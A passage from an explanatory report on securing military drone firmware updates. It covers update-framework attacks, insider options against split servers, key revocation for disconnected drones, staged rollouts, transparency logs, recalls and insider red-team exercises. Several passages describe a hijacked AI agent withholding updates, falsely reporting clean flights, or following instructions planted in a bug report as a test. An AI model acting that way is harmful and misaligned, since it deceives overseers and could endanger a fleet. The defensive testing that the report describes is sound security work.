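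|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Offers an older release | The version number is lower than one the drone has already seen |
| Freeze | Keeps repeating that nothing is new | The timestamp expires |
| Mix-and-match | Combines new firmware with old settings | The versions do not match the snapshot |
| Endless data | Sends data until the storage is full | The drone stops at the signed file size |
| Fast-forward | Pushes version numbers far too high | After the owners replace the keys, the drone discards the inflated numbers |

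A freeze attack leaves the drone with working software that lacks the latest fixes. Expiry alerts the operators but cannot deliver the missing update. It also requires a person or system to keep signing fresh timestamps. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* describes these "heartbeats" as by far the most controversial part of the design, because they address a fairly narrow threat. The threat is broader for a weapon, since an enemy can jam radio links for weeks and benefits from every fix that does not arrive.

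TUF also lets the device require several signatures. According to The Update Framework, an attacker with fewer keys than required should not be able to compromise it. But Positive Technologies' *PT-2020-18981 · Update Framework · Tuf* (2020) describes a bug in TUF's own software that let a person with one valid key create several valid signatures and meet the threshold alone. The drone must therefore count different keys, not signatures, and testers should try to trick it with two signatures from the same officer.

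### What an insider with one server can do

Uptane extends TUF to cars and trucks, whose many small computers come from different suppliers. The standard mentions military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft as other possible uses. Its main addition is to divide the work between two servers. People control the Image repository, which holds the approved files and changes fairly rarely. The Director repository, which is mostly automated, keeps a record of what each vehicle has installed and signs instructions for that vehicle.

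In the drone program, the altitude fix might arrive like this:

1. The drone sends the Director a signed report of the software on each of its processors.
2. The Director compares the report with its inventory and signs an instruction to install the new flight firmware on this drone.
3. The drone fetches the list of approved files from the Image repository and checks that both the army and the vendor have signed it.
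4. It checks that the two servers agree on the file's hash, size, hardware type and release number.
5. It downloads the firmware, checks the hash, and installs it while parked, with a backup of the old version.

Neither server can install a file alone, so an insider who controls one of them has limited options.

| What the insider controls | What they can do | What the drone still prevents |
|---|---|---|
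| Director | Withhold updates, or order genuine files that work badly together | Installing a file the army and vendor never signed, or an older one |
| Image repository, but not the signers' keys | Delete or withhold files | Changing a file or the signed list |
| Director and the army's signing key | The same as with the Director alone | Installing new code without the vendor's signature |
| Director and both signing keys | Install anything | Nothing |
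| Build server, before approval | Hide malicious code in a release that everybody signs | Nothing |

The Director's row matters most when automated systems run the pipeline. An AI agent that took over the Director could keep all 2,000 drones on old firmware, which might be serious in wartime, but it could not install its own firmware on them. It could do that if it took over an ordinary single update server that also held the signing key.

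Uptane assumes that an attacker may control either server but not both. That assumption is false if one administrator account manages both or if both run on the same cloud platform. Like the rebuild servers, the two servers need different administrators and networks.

Uptane also lets weak processors check only the Director's signature and leave the full comparison to the vehicle's main computer. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* acknowledges that such a processor has no truly secure way to cancel a signing key. In the drones, an attacker who controlled the Director and the main computer could then load any software onto such a processor, so the processor that fires the weapon should make every check itself.

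### A drone out of contact for a month

Canceling a stolen key protects only devices that learn of the cancellation. Certificate authorities announce canceled certificates in signed revocation lists. The Department of Defense requires online authorities to issue a list at least daily. Offline authorities, such as the root, must issue one at least every 28 days, or every 90 days if they certify only internal devices. After a key compromise, most offline authorities must issue a list within six hours, and the others within 18 hours.

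Suppose a drone loses contact on March 1. Its copy of the root's list dates from February 20 and is valid until March 20. On March 5, a thief copies the key of an authority just below the root. The root issues an emergency list within six hours, but the drone does not receive it, so the drone will accept the stolen key until its old list expires. Until then, the thief can use the key to certify a new signing key and to issue fresh daily lists in the authority's name. If the drone requires only one signature, anyone who can connect a cable to it can install the thief's firmware.

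After March 20, the drone can at least detect that its information is out of date. DoD policy then requires users to reject the certificate or make "an informed decision to accept the risk", which may occasionally be necessary for urgent operations. A drone cannot make an informed decision, so the army has to program a rule or have a commander decide.

| Situation | What the drone should do |
|---|---|
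| It starts with its installed software, and its lists have expired | Start and fly |
| Someone offers an update with fresh lists and a fresh timestamp | Install it if all the signatures and version numbers are right |
| Someone offers an update without fresh lists | Refuse, unless two officers at the ground station accept the risk on the record |
| Someone offers a version below the minimum | Refuse, with no override |
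| The drone learns that a key is canceled | Stop installing files that depend on it, and ask for orders about software already installed |

The drone can start with expired lists because its software was acceptable on February 28 and has not changed. If expiry grounded the drone, an enemy could disable the fleet by jamming its radios for a month. Cancellation needs the same caution, because otherwise an insider able to cancel the army's release key could ground every drone with one message.

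Refusing updates without fresh lists is less limiting than it seems, because a courier who brings a new release to a forward base can bring the latest lists and timestamp on the same storage device. The override is for a base that is cut off and has only a release it received earlier. Even with the override, the drone should require signatures from both the army and its co-signer. If the two signers' certificates depend on different authorities, this requirement protects a disconnected drone better than any revocation list, because it works from the moment a key is stolen.

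The drone also needs a reliable source for the date. It should not take the time from satellite navigation alone, since an enemy can fake those signals and make an expired list look current. It can keep a battery-powered clock, store the latest time found in any signed message, and never set the clock earlier than that.

When the drone regains contact on April 1, it should first catch up on changes to the root keys. Uptane requires each new root list to be signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. A drone with version 7 of the list therefore has to fetch versions 8, 9 and 10 in order, so the army has to keep all of them available. The drone can then update its clock and revocation lists, send an attestation report, install new software and receive its next mission.

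### The attack on Russia's "1001" firmware

There is little public evidence about attacks on real drone updates. The best-known case concerns "1001", modified firmware that a group of Russian volunteers makes for drones from DJI, a Chinese consumer brand that both sides use in Ukraine. The firmware removes the manufacturer's flight limits and makes the drones harder to detect. Service centers install it from special laptops called terminals, which receive new versions from the group's servers.

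In July 2025 the group announced that hackers had broken into the servers, displayed false messages on the terminals and shut the system down. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, the developers called the risk of malicious code in the firmware "extremely low" but told operators to disconnect their terminals. They later said they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes (Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*).

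All of this comes from the developers' posts on the messaging service Telegram, and they had a reason to reassure their users. Nobody has claimed responsibility for the attack. The developers also claimed to have modified about 200,000 drones by March 2025. Outsiders cannot verify that number, though Shakirov considers it plausible. He estimates that the shutdown could have delayed 500 to 560 drones a day.

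Neither account reveals whether the terminals or the drones checked a signature on the firmware. The case is therefore not evidence that signing protected them, and the attackers may not have tried to alter the files. It is better evidence about availability, because a drone that checks every signature still gets no update when its only server is down. The army should therefore also be able to load signed releases from a storage device delivered by courier.

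An earlier attack, in February 2024, hit COS Project, another Russian volunteer effort, which makes firmware for drone controllers. Ukraine's military intelligence service was one of two groups to take credit. A Kyiv Post report, apparently on the same operation, relays the service's claim that Russian forces lost access to their drones. Shakirov says only that users could not update their controllers, which is the safer assumption because attackers tend to exaggerate such results.

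### A bad release with good signatures

If the army and the vendor both mistakenly sign the altitude fix with the four lines that shut down the motors, the drone's hardware will accept it. The boot ROM and the bootloader find valid signatures, the version number is the newest, and the two servers agree. All 2,000 drones then send attestation reports that match the approved release. Uptane explicitly excludes malware in trusted packages and attacks on the build system from its scope.

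The version counter may even slow the recovery. After the motors stop, the army will want to reinstall last month's firmware, but the drones will reject it if the army has already raised the minimum version. Engineers would then have to rebuild the old code with a new version number and collect every signature while the fleet is grounded.

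## Deploying in stages, recalling releases and testing the controls

A bad release with valid signatures does less harm if only a few drones have installed it when somebody notices the problem. The army can therefore install each release on a small group of drones first and add more only while the results are good. It also needs a way to undo a release, and evidence that its controls work against someone trying to beat them.

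### Starting with 20 drones

Suppose every drone flies twice a day, and the army sends out the altitude fix on this schedule:

| Drones with the new release | Length of stage | Flights so far | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of having appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 days | 280 | About 1 flight in 94 |
| 200 | 7 days | 3,080 | About 1 in 1,030 |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 9,080 | About 1 in 3,030 |
| 2,000 | From day 18 | | |

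The last column follows from a short calculation. If a fault appears once in 1,000 flights, the chance that a flight goes without it is 0.999, and the chance that *n* flights all do is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995 flights

Twenty drones would need 75 days to make that many flights, and 200 drones would need about eight. The whole fleet would need only 18 hours, but a fault that crashes the aircraft would destroy about four of its drones a day. The first group is meant to catch gross faults. If the new firmware fails on one flight in ten, 20 drones have a 98.5% chance of revealing the fault on the first day. CrowdStrike's faulty rule file crashed machines as soon as they read it, so a first group would have exposed it within minutes.

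The arithmetic holds only if the trial flights resemble later flights. Testing twenty drones at one desert base will not reveal a fault that occurs only when ice forms on the propellers. The army should pick one or two aircraft from each of many units for the first group, which also ensures that no unit loses all its drones to a bad release. These aircraft should fly over friendly territory if possible, because at the front a motor failure looks much like a shootdown.

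The approvers need to write down the criteria for continuing before the first flight, and a simple count of crashes is a poor criterion. Suppose the old firmware loses one drone in 200 flights for ordinary reasons, so the army expects 1.4 losses in the first stage. If the army halts at three losses, it will halt 17% of releases that are no worse than the old firmware and miss 47% of those that double the loss rate. It would do better to halt on any unexplained motor stop, ignored command or restart, even if the drone lands safely. The criteria should also require a minimum number of flights as well as days, because a week when storms prevent flying produces no evidence.

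Someone outside the program office must be able to stop the rollout. The head of the verifiers or any unit commander should be able to halt it on their own authority, while resuming it should require the same approvals as a release. Each new stage should require a fresh signature, so the rollout stops if nobody acts.

An attacker who controls the Director, the server that tells each drone what to install, might ignore the stages and offer the release to all 2,000 drones on the first day. The approvers can prevent this by including the permitted drones' serial numbers in the signed list of files. Each drone then checks the list for its own number before installing the release. The approvers also need flight reports that come directly from the drones. If one AI agent both runs the rollout and summarizes the flight data, an attacker who takes over the agent can falsely report 280 clean flights.

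A rollout of 17 days is too slow for a fix against new jamming, but even one day helps, because twenty drones that each fly six times have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects one flight in 40. The Department of Defense does not include staged rollouts in its list of software factory activities. The closest activity is an operational assessment of an early fielding, which the department marks "AS REQUIRED", meaning that a program or its overseers may ask for it.

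More flights will not reveal a hidden trigger that cannot fire during the trial. If the four lines of code stop the motors on November 1 and the rollout ends in August, the fault will not appear in 3,000 flights or in three million. An insider who knows the schedule will choose a date after the last stage.

The army can look for malicious code set to activate on a certain date by keeping a few drones on a test stand, with their motors running day and night and their clocks set 60 days ahead. Such code should then activate on the stand 60 days before it would in the fleet. The stand also has to simulate satellite signals for the later date, because the code may take the time from the satellites instead of the drone's clock. These drones can't go back to their units, since the firmware never sets the clock back. The test would still miss code that also needs the drone to be in a certain place,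 or to receive a radio message that only the enemy knows.

### Keeping more than one version in service

A staged rollout leaves the fleet on mixed versions for a few weeks, and the army could keep it mixed permanently. Suppose 200 drones always stay four weekly releases behind the rest. If an insider puts the motor shutdown into release 41 and it fires within four weeks, those 200 keep flying. But the insider can defeat the delay by setting the shutdown to fire later, when those drones have installed release 41 too.

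A longer delay protects against a more patient saboteur, but it leaves known flaws open for longer, and an enemy who learns of one can attack the drones that still have it. Engineers could add only the security fixes to the older version, but those fixes pass through the same pipeline and can also carry sabotage.

Mixed versions also multiply the testing. With three versions of the firmware, two of the ground station and three sets of recognition weights in service, there are 18 combinations to test instead of one. Every new settings file has to work on each firmware version that reads it. The army must also keep the drones' minimum version number low enough for the oldest group.

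Two separately written versions of the firmware would give stronger protection, because an insider in one team could not reach the other team's code. But the army would pay for nearly everything twice, and both versions might still share a compiler and the recognition weights. Writing two versions could be worthwhile for the small guard program that limits where and when a drone may fire. For the rest of the software, keeping a group of 200 drones a few weeks behind on updates is probably as much variety as the army can afford to test. That group would at least give the army some aircraft to fly after a disastrous release.

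### Logging every signed release

Staged deployment and delays apply to releases that everyone knows about. An insider with access to the signing keys might sign a special version and send it to ten drones in one unit. Remote attestation can expose that version after the drones have started and reported it, and a transparency log can expose it earlier.

A transparency log is a list of every signed release. Its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. The drone installs a file only if the file comes with proof that it is in the log, so the insider cannot get a version installed without making it visible to everyone who reads the log.

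The proof uses a tree of hashes like the one in an LMS key. Suppose the log holds eight releases, A to H, and a drone receives release C. The log supplies three hashes: one for D, one for the pair A and B, and one for the group E to H. The drone then does the following:

1. It hashes C and combines the result with D's hash.
2. It combines that with the hash for A and B.
3. It combines that with the hash for E to H.
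4. It compares the final result with the top hash of the tree, which the log has signed.

If C were not in the log, the results would differ. The proof stays short as the log grows. For a million entries, it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Websites already depend on such logs. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites, and somebody used it to spy on people in Iran. Browsers accepted it because the signature was genuine. Chrome and Safari now check that a public website's certificate comes with evidence that it was submitted to public logs, where the site's owner can look for certificates that nobody requested.

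A dishonest log operator could show the drones one list and the readers another. To prevent this, several outside organizations can act as witnesses. Each records the last top hash it saw, checks that the new tree contains all the old entries unchanged, and adds its signature. If the drones require signatures from two of three witnesses, an attacker must control the log and two witnesses to hide a release.

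An army cannot publish its log as freely as a browser company can. An enemy could learn, even from bare hashes, how often the drones' software changes and when a large update is coming. The log can run on a classified network instead, open only to the verifiers, the inspector general and the vendor or ally that co-signs releases. Each entry might hold a release number, a time, and a hash of the file combined with a random number. Without the random number, a reader with a copy of some firmware could check whether it was in the log.

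Some versions, such as one for a special forces unit, may be too secret for most of the log's readers. Such a version can still have an entry, and one person with the right clearance has to confirm that it is legitimate. The other readers learn that a special version exists but not what it does. A drone without a network connection can receive the proof on the same storage device as the file.

All this depends on somebody reading the log. A simple program can compare new entries with the approvers' records every hour and raise an alarm at any entry they did not approve. If the drones wait until an entry is a day old before installing the file, the people monitoring the log have time to block it. Checking the log won't catch a malicious release that the approvers signed by mistake, because its entry looks normal.

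### Recalling a bad release

Before recalling a release, the army has to work out whether the fault lies in the file or the key. If the approvers signed the motor shutdown without noticing it, the key is sound, and a signed order that blocks that one file by its hash is enough. Canceling the key would also invalidate every good release signed with it.

If a thief has the key, the army must cancel it, but officers should first sign the current good release with a new key and deliver it. A drone that received the cancellation first might have nothing it could install. The thief can still use the old key until the cancellation arrives, which is another reason for the drones to also require a co-signer's signature.

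The army should prepare a standby release in advance so that it can get back to working software if a new release fails. Reinstalling last month's firmware could reopen an old flaw, and the version counter may block it anyway. Suppose release 40 is in service and release 41 contains the altitude fix. Before sending out 41, engineers also build release 42 from the code of release 40 plus any security fixes in 41. The approvers examine and sign both. If 41 fails, the army sends out 42, which every drone accepts because its number is higher.

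The standby release adds a second round of testing each time, so the army may want one only for the flight and weapon-control firmware. An attacker who obtained release 42 could install it early, but that would only remove the altitude fix. The larger risk is that the sabotage was already in release 40. Before choosing a version to return to, investigators need to find the commit that introduced the malicious code and rebuild the older releases to see which contain it.

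Sometimes the fastest remedy is a telephone call rather than a software update. If engineers discover on October 25 that the drones' motors will stop on November 1, a call can keep the fleet on the ground that day. It may also reach a unit whose drones have been out of contact for weeks.

Some drones will not accept any update. A failed installation may have damaged both copies of the bootloader, or a faulty clock may have jumped ten years ahead, so that every signed list looks expired. The boot ROM therefore needs a recovery mode that loads a bootloader over a cable. If that takes a technician half an hour per drone, 25 technicians working eight hours a day can restore all 2,000 in five days. If they have to open each drone and replace a chip, which takes four hours, the job takes 40 days.

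Recovery mode must check signatures as strictly as a normal startup does. If it accepted unsigned software for repairs, it would be the easiest way for an insider in a hangar to load unauthorized software. Technicians' laptops also need protection, because in a large recall those laptops connect to every aircraft. The army can learn how long a recall takes by moving 20 drones to the standby release every few months and timing the process.

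### Playing the insider

Each control may work when engineers test it alone and still fail in combination with the others. To test them together, the army can have a trusted tester act as an insider and try to get a harmless marker onto a drone. The marker might be a line of text, such as "EXERCISE 7", that the firmware writes to its log at startup. An exercise could run like this:

1. A commander authorizes it in writing. A control group of two or three people knows the plan and keeps a sealed copy of the marker.
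2. The control group picks one target drone, removes its weapon and ties it down. The marker works only on that drone's serial number.
3. The tester receives the access of a particular person or machine, such as an engineer, a build-server administrator or the bug-fixing agent.
4. The tester tries to get the marker reviewed, built, approved, signed and installed, and records the time of each attempt.
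5. The exercise ends when the marker starts on the drone, someone raises the alarm or time runs out.
6. Engineers remove the marker from the source, caches and artifact stores, and replace every credential that the tester used.

Giving the tester access at the start saves weeks of phishing and shows what happens after an attacker takes over an account, which is more useful to know. The tester can simulate a hijacked AI agent in two ways. They can use the agent's credentials directly, which tests its permissions, or hide instructions in a bug report and see whether the agent follows them, which also tests the agent itself. The army needs both tests, because an agent that ignores one planted instruction may follow the next.

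| What to measure | How to use the result |
|---|---|
| Which controls the tester got past, and which one stopped the attempt | Repair or drop controls that made no difference |
| How many accounts the tester needed | Treat any release with only one as a serious failure |
| Time from the first forbidden act to an alarm, and from the alarm to a halt | Make the first rollout stage longer than the two combined |
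| How many drones would have installed the marker by then | Estimate the damage from a real attack |
| Time needed to list every affected drone and restore it | Plan technicians, cables and spare parts |
| Honest releases that staff blocked by mistake | Judge what the extra caution costs |

A real insider might explain away an alarm as part of the exercise, so defenders should treat every alarm as real until the control group has compared the file with its sealed copy. The tester learns how to beat the system, so they should face the same screening as the people who hold the signing keys.

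The exercises are more useful for finding weaknesses than for showing that none exist, because a few failed attempts prove little. If testers fail ten times out of ten, their true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, by the same 95% standard as before. To show that it is below 5%, they would have to fail 59 times in a row, and the result would apply only to attackers no better than the testers.

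### What GAO and DOT&E have published

In the United States, two offices publish most of the independent evidence on whether weapons withstand cyberattack. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

GAO and DOT&E have found serious weaknesses for years. In a 2018 report, GAO auditors wrote that operational testers routinely found mission-critical cyber vulnerabilities in weapons under development, according to HSToday's *GAO*. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* (2019) warned that tests without a fully representative threat may leave units with "a false sense of confidence". At the time, the Pentagon's red teams were falling further behind hostile states' hackers.

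More recent results are mixed. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, two partly so and four not, primarily because of vulnerabilities to cyberattack. Over the previous nine years it had judged only 30% survivable, but 12 systems are too few to establish a trend. Red teams are also finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. But programs placed some networks and subsystems off-limits to cyber testers, and some tested systems differed from those the forces received.

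The same report recommends cyber assessments of software factories and their supply chains. DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program supported more than 70 events that year, but the published summary does not identify any of them as a test of a software factory or a release path. Such a test may still have taken place, because the program gives its detailed results to network owners in classified form and labels five of its special assessments only "Other".

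In nine missions, teams tested the physical security of military sites, and at several they found weaknesses that could allow a cyberattack. The Army has also begun assessing the buildings, networks and staff responses to phishing at its own test organizations. An intruder at one of these organizations could falsify the reports that approvers read before a release, but would need another way to change the software.

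Testers have some reason to examine other threats before sabotaged releases. DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions in fiscal year 2023, and an enemy who can do that does not need an accomplice in a software factory. However, an enemy using radio normally has to reach each target, while a sabotaged release spreads to the whole fleet without further effort.

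GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the most expensive weapon programs and tracks whether they complete key cyber assessments before certain milestones. The program to replace the B-52 bomber's engines, for example, plans two key cyber tests after production starts. DoD guidance recommended doing them during development, because late testing leaves less time and money for repairs. An aircraft can pass such tests on time even if testers have never attacked the servers that build its software.

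DoD rules allow a test of the release path but do not clearly require one. The Department of Defense marks continuous monitoring of a software factory's controls REQUIRED, along with cyber operational testing of the finished system. It marks persistent tests, in which testers may probe the live system at any time, only AS REQUIRED. In its guidance, the Department of War extends developmental cyber testing to weapons already in service when their software changes, and tells planners to characterize the "attack surface", meaning all the places where an attacker could get in. A drone program could include its build servers and signing service in the attack surface and test them on that basis.

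The program may have to organize this itself, because DOT&E has lost most of its staff. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), which cites GAO, DOT&E's authorized civilian positions were cut from 126 to 30. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173, partly because it merged some entries. Staff told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, or programs in fields they did not know well. In August 2025, DOT&E could not send anyone to observe a cyber assessment of the department's cloud office software.

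Fast-track programs get even less oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track acquisition route as of February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. A new drone that the army wanted quickly might well be among the other 95 or so.
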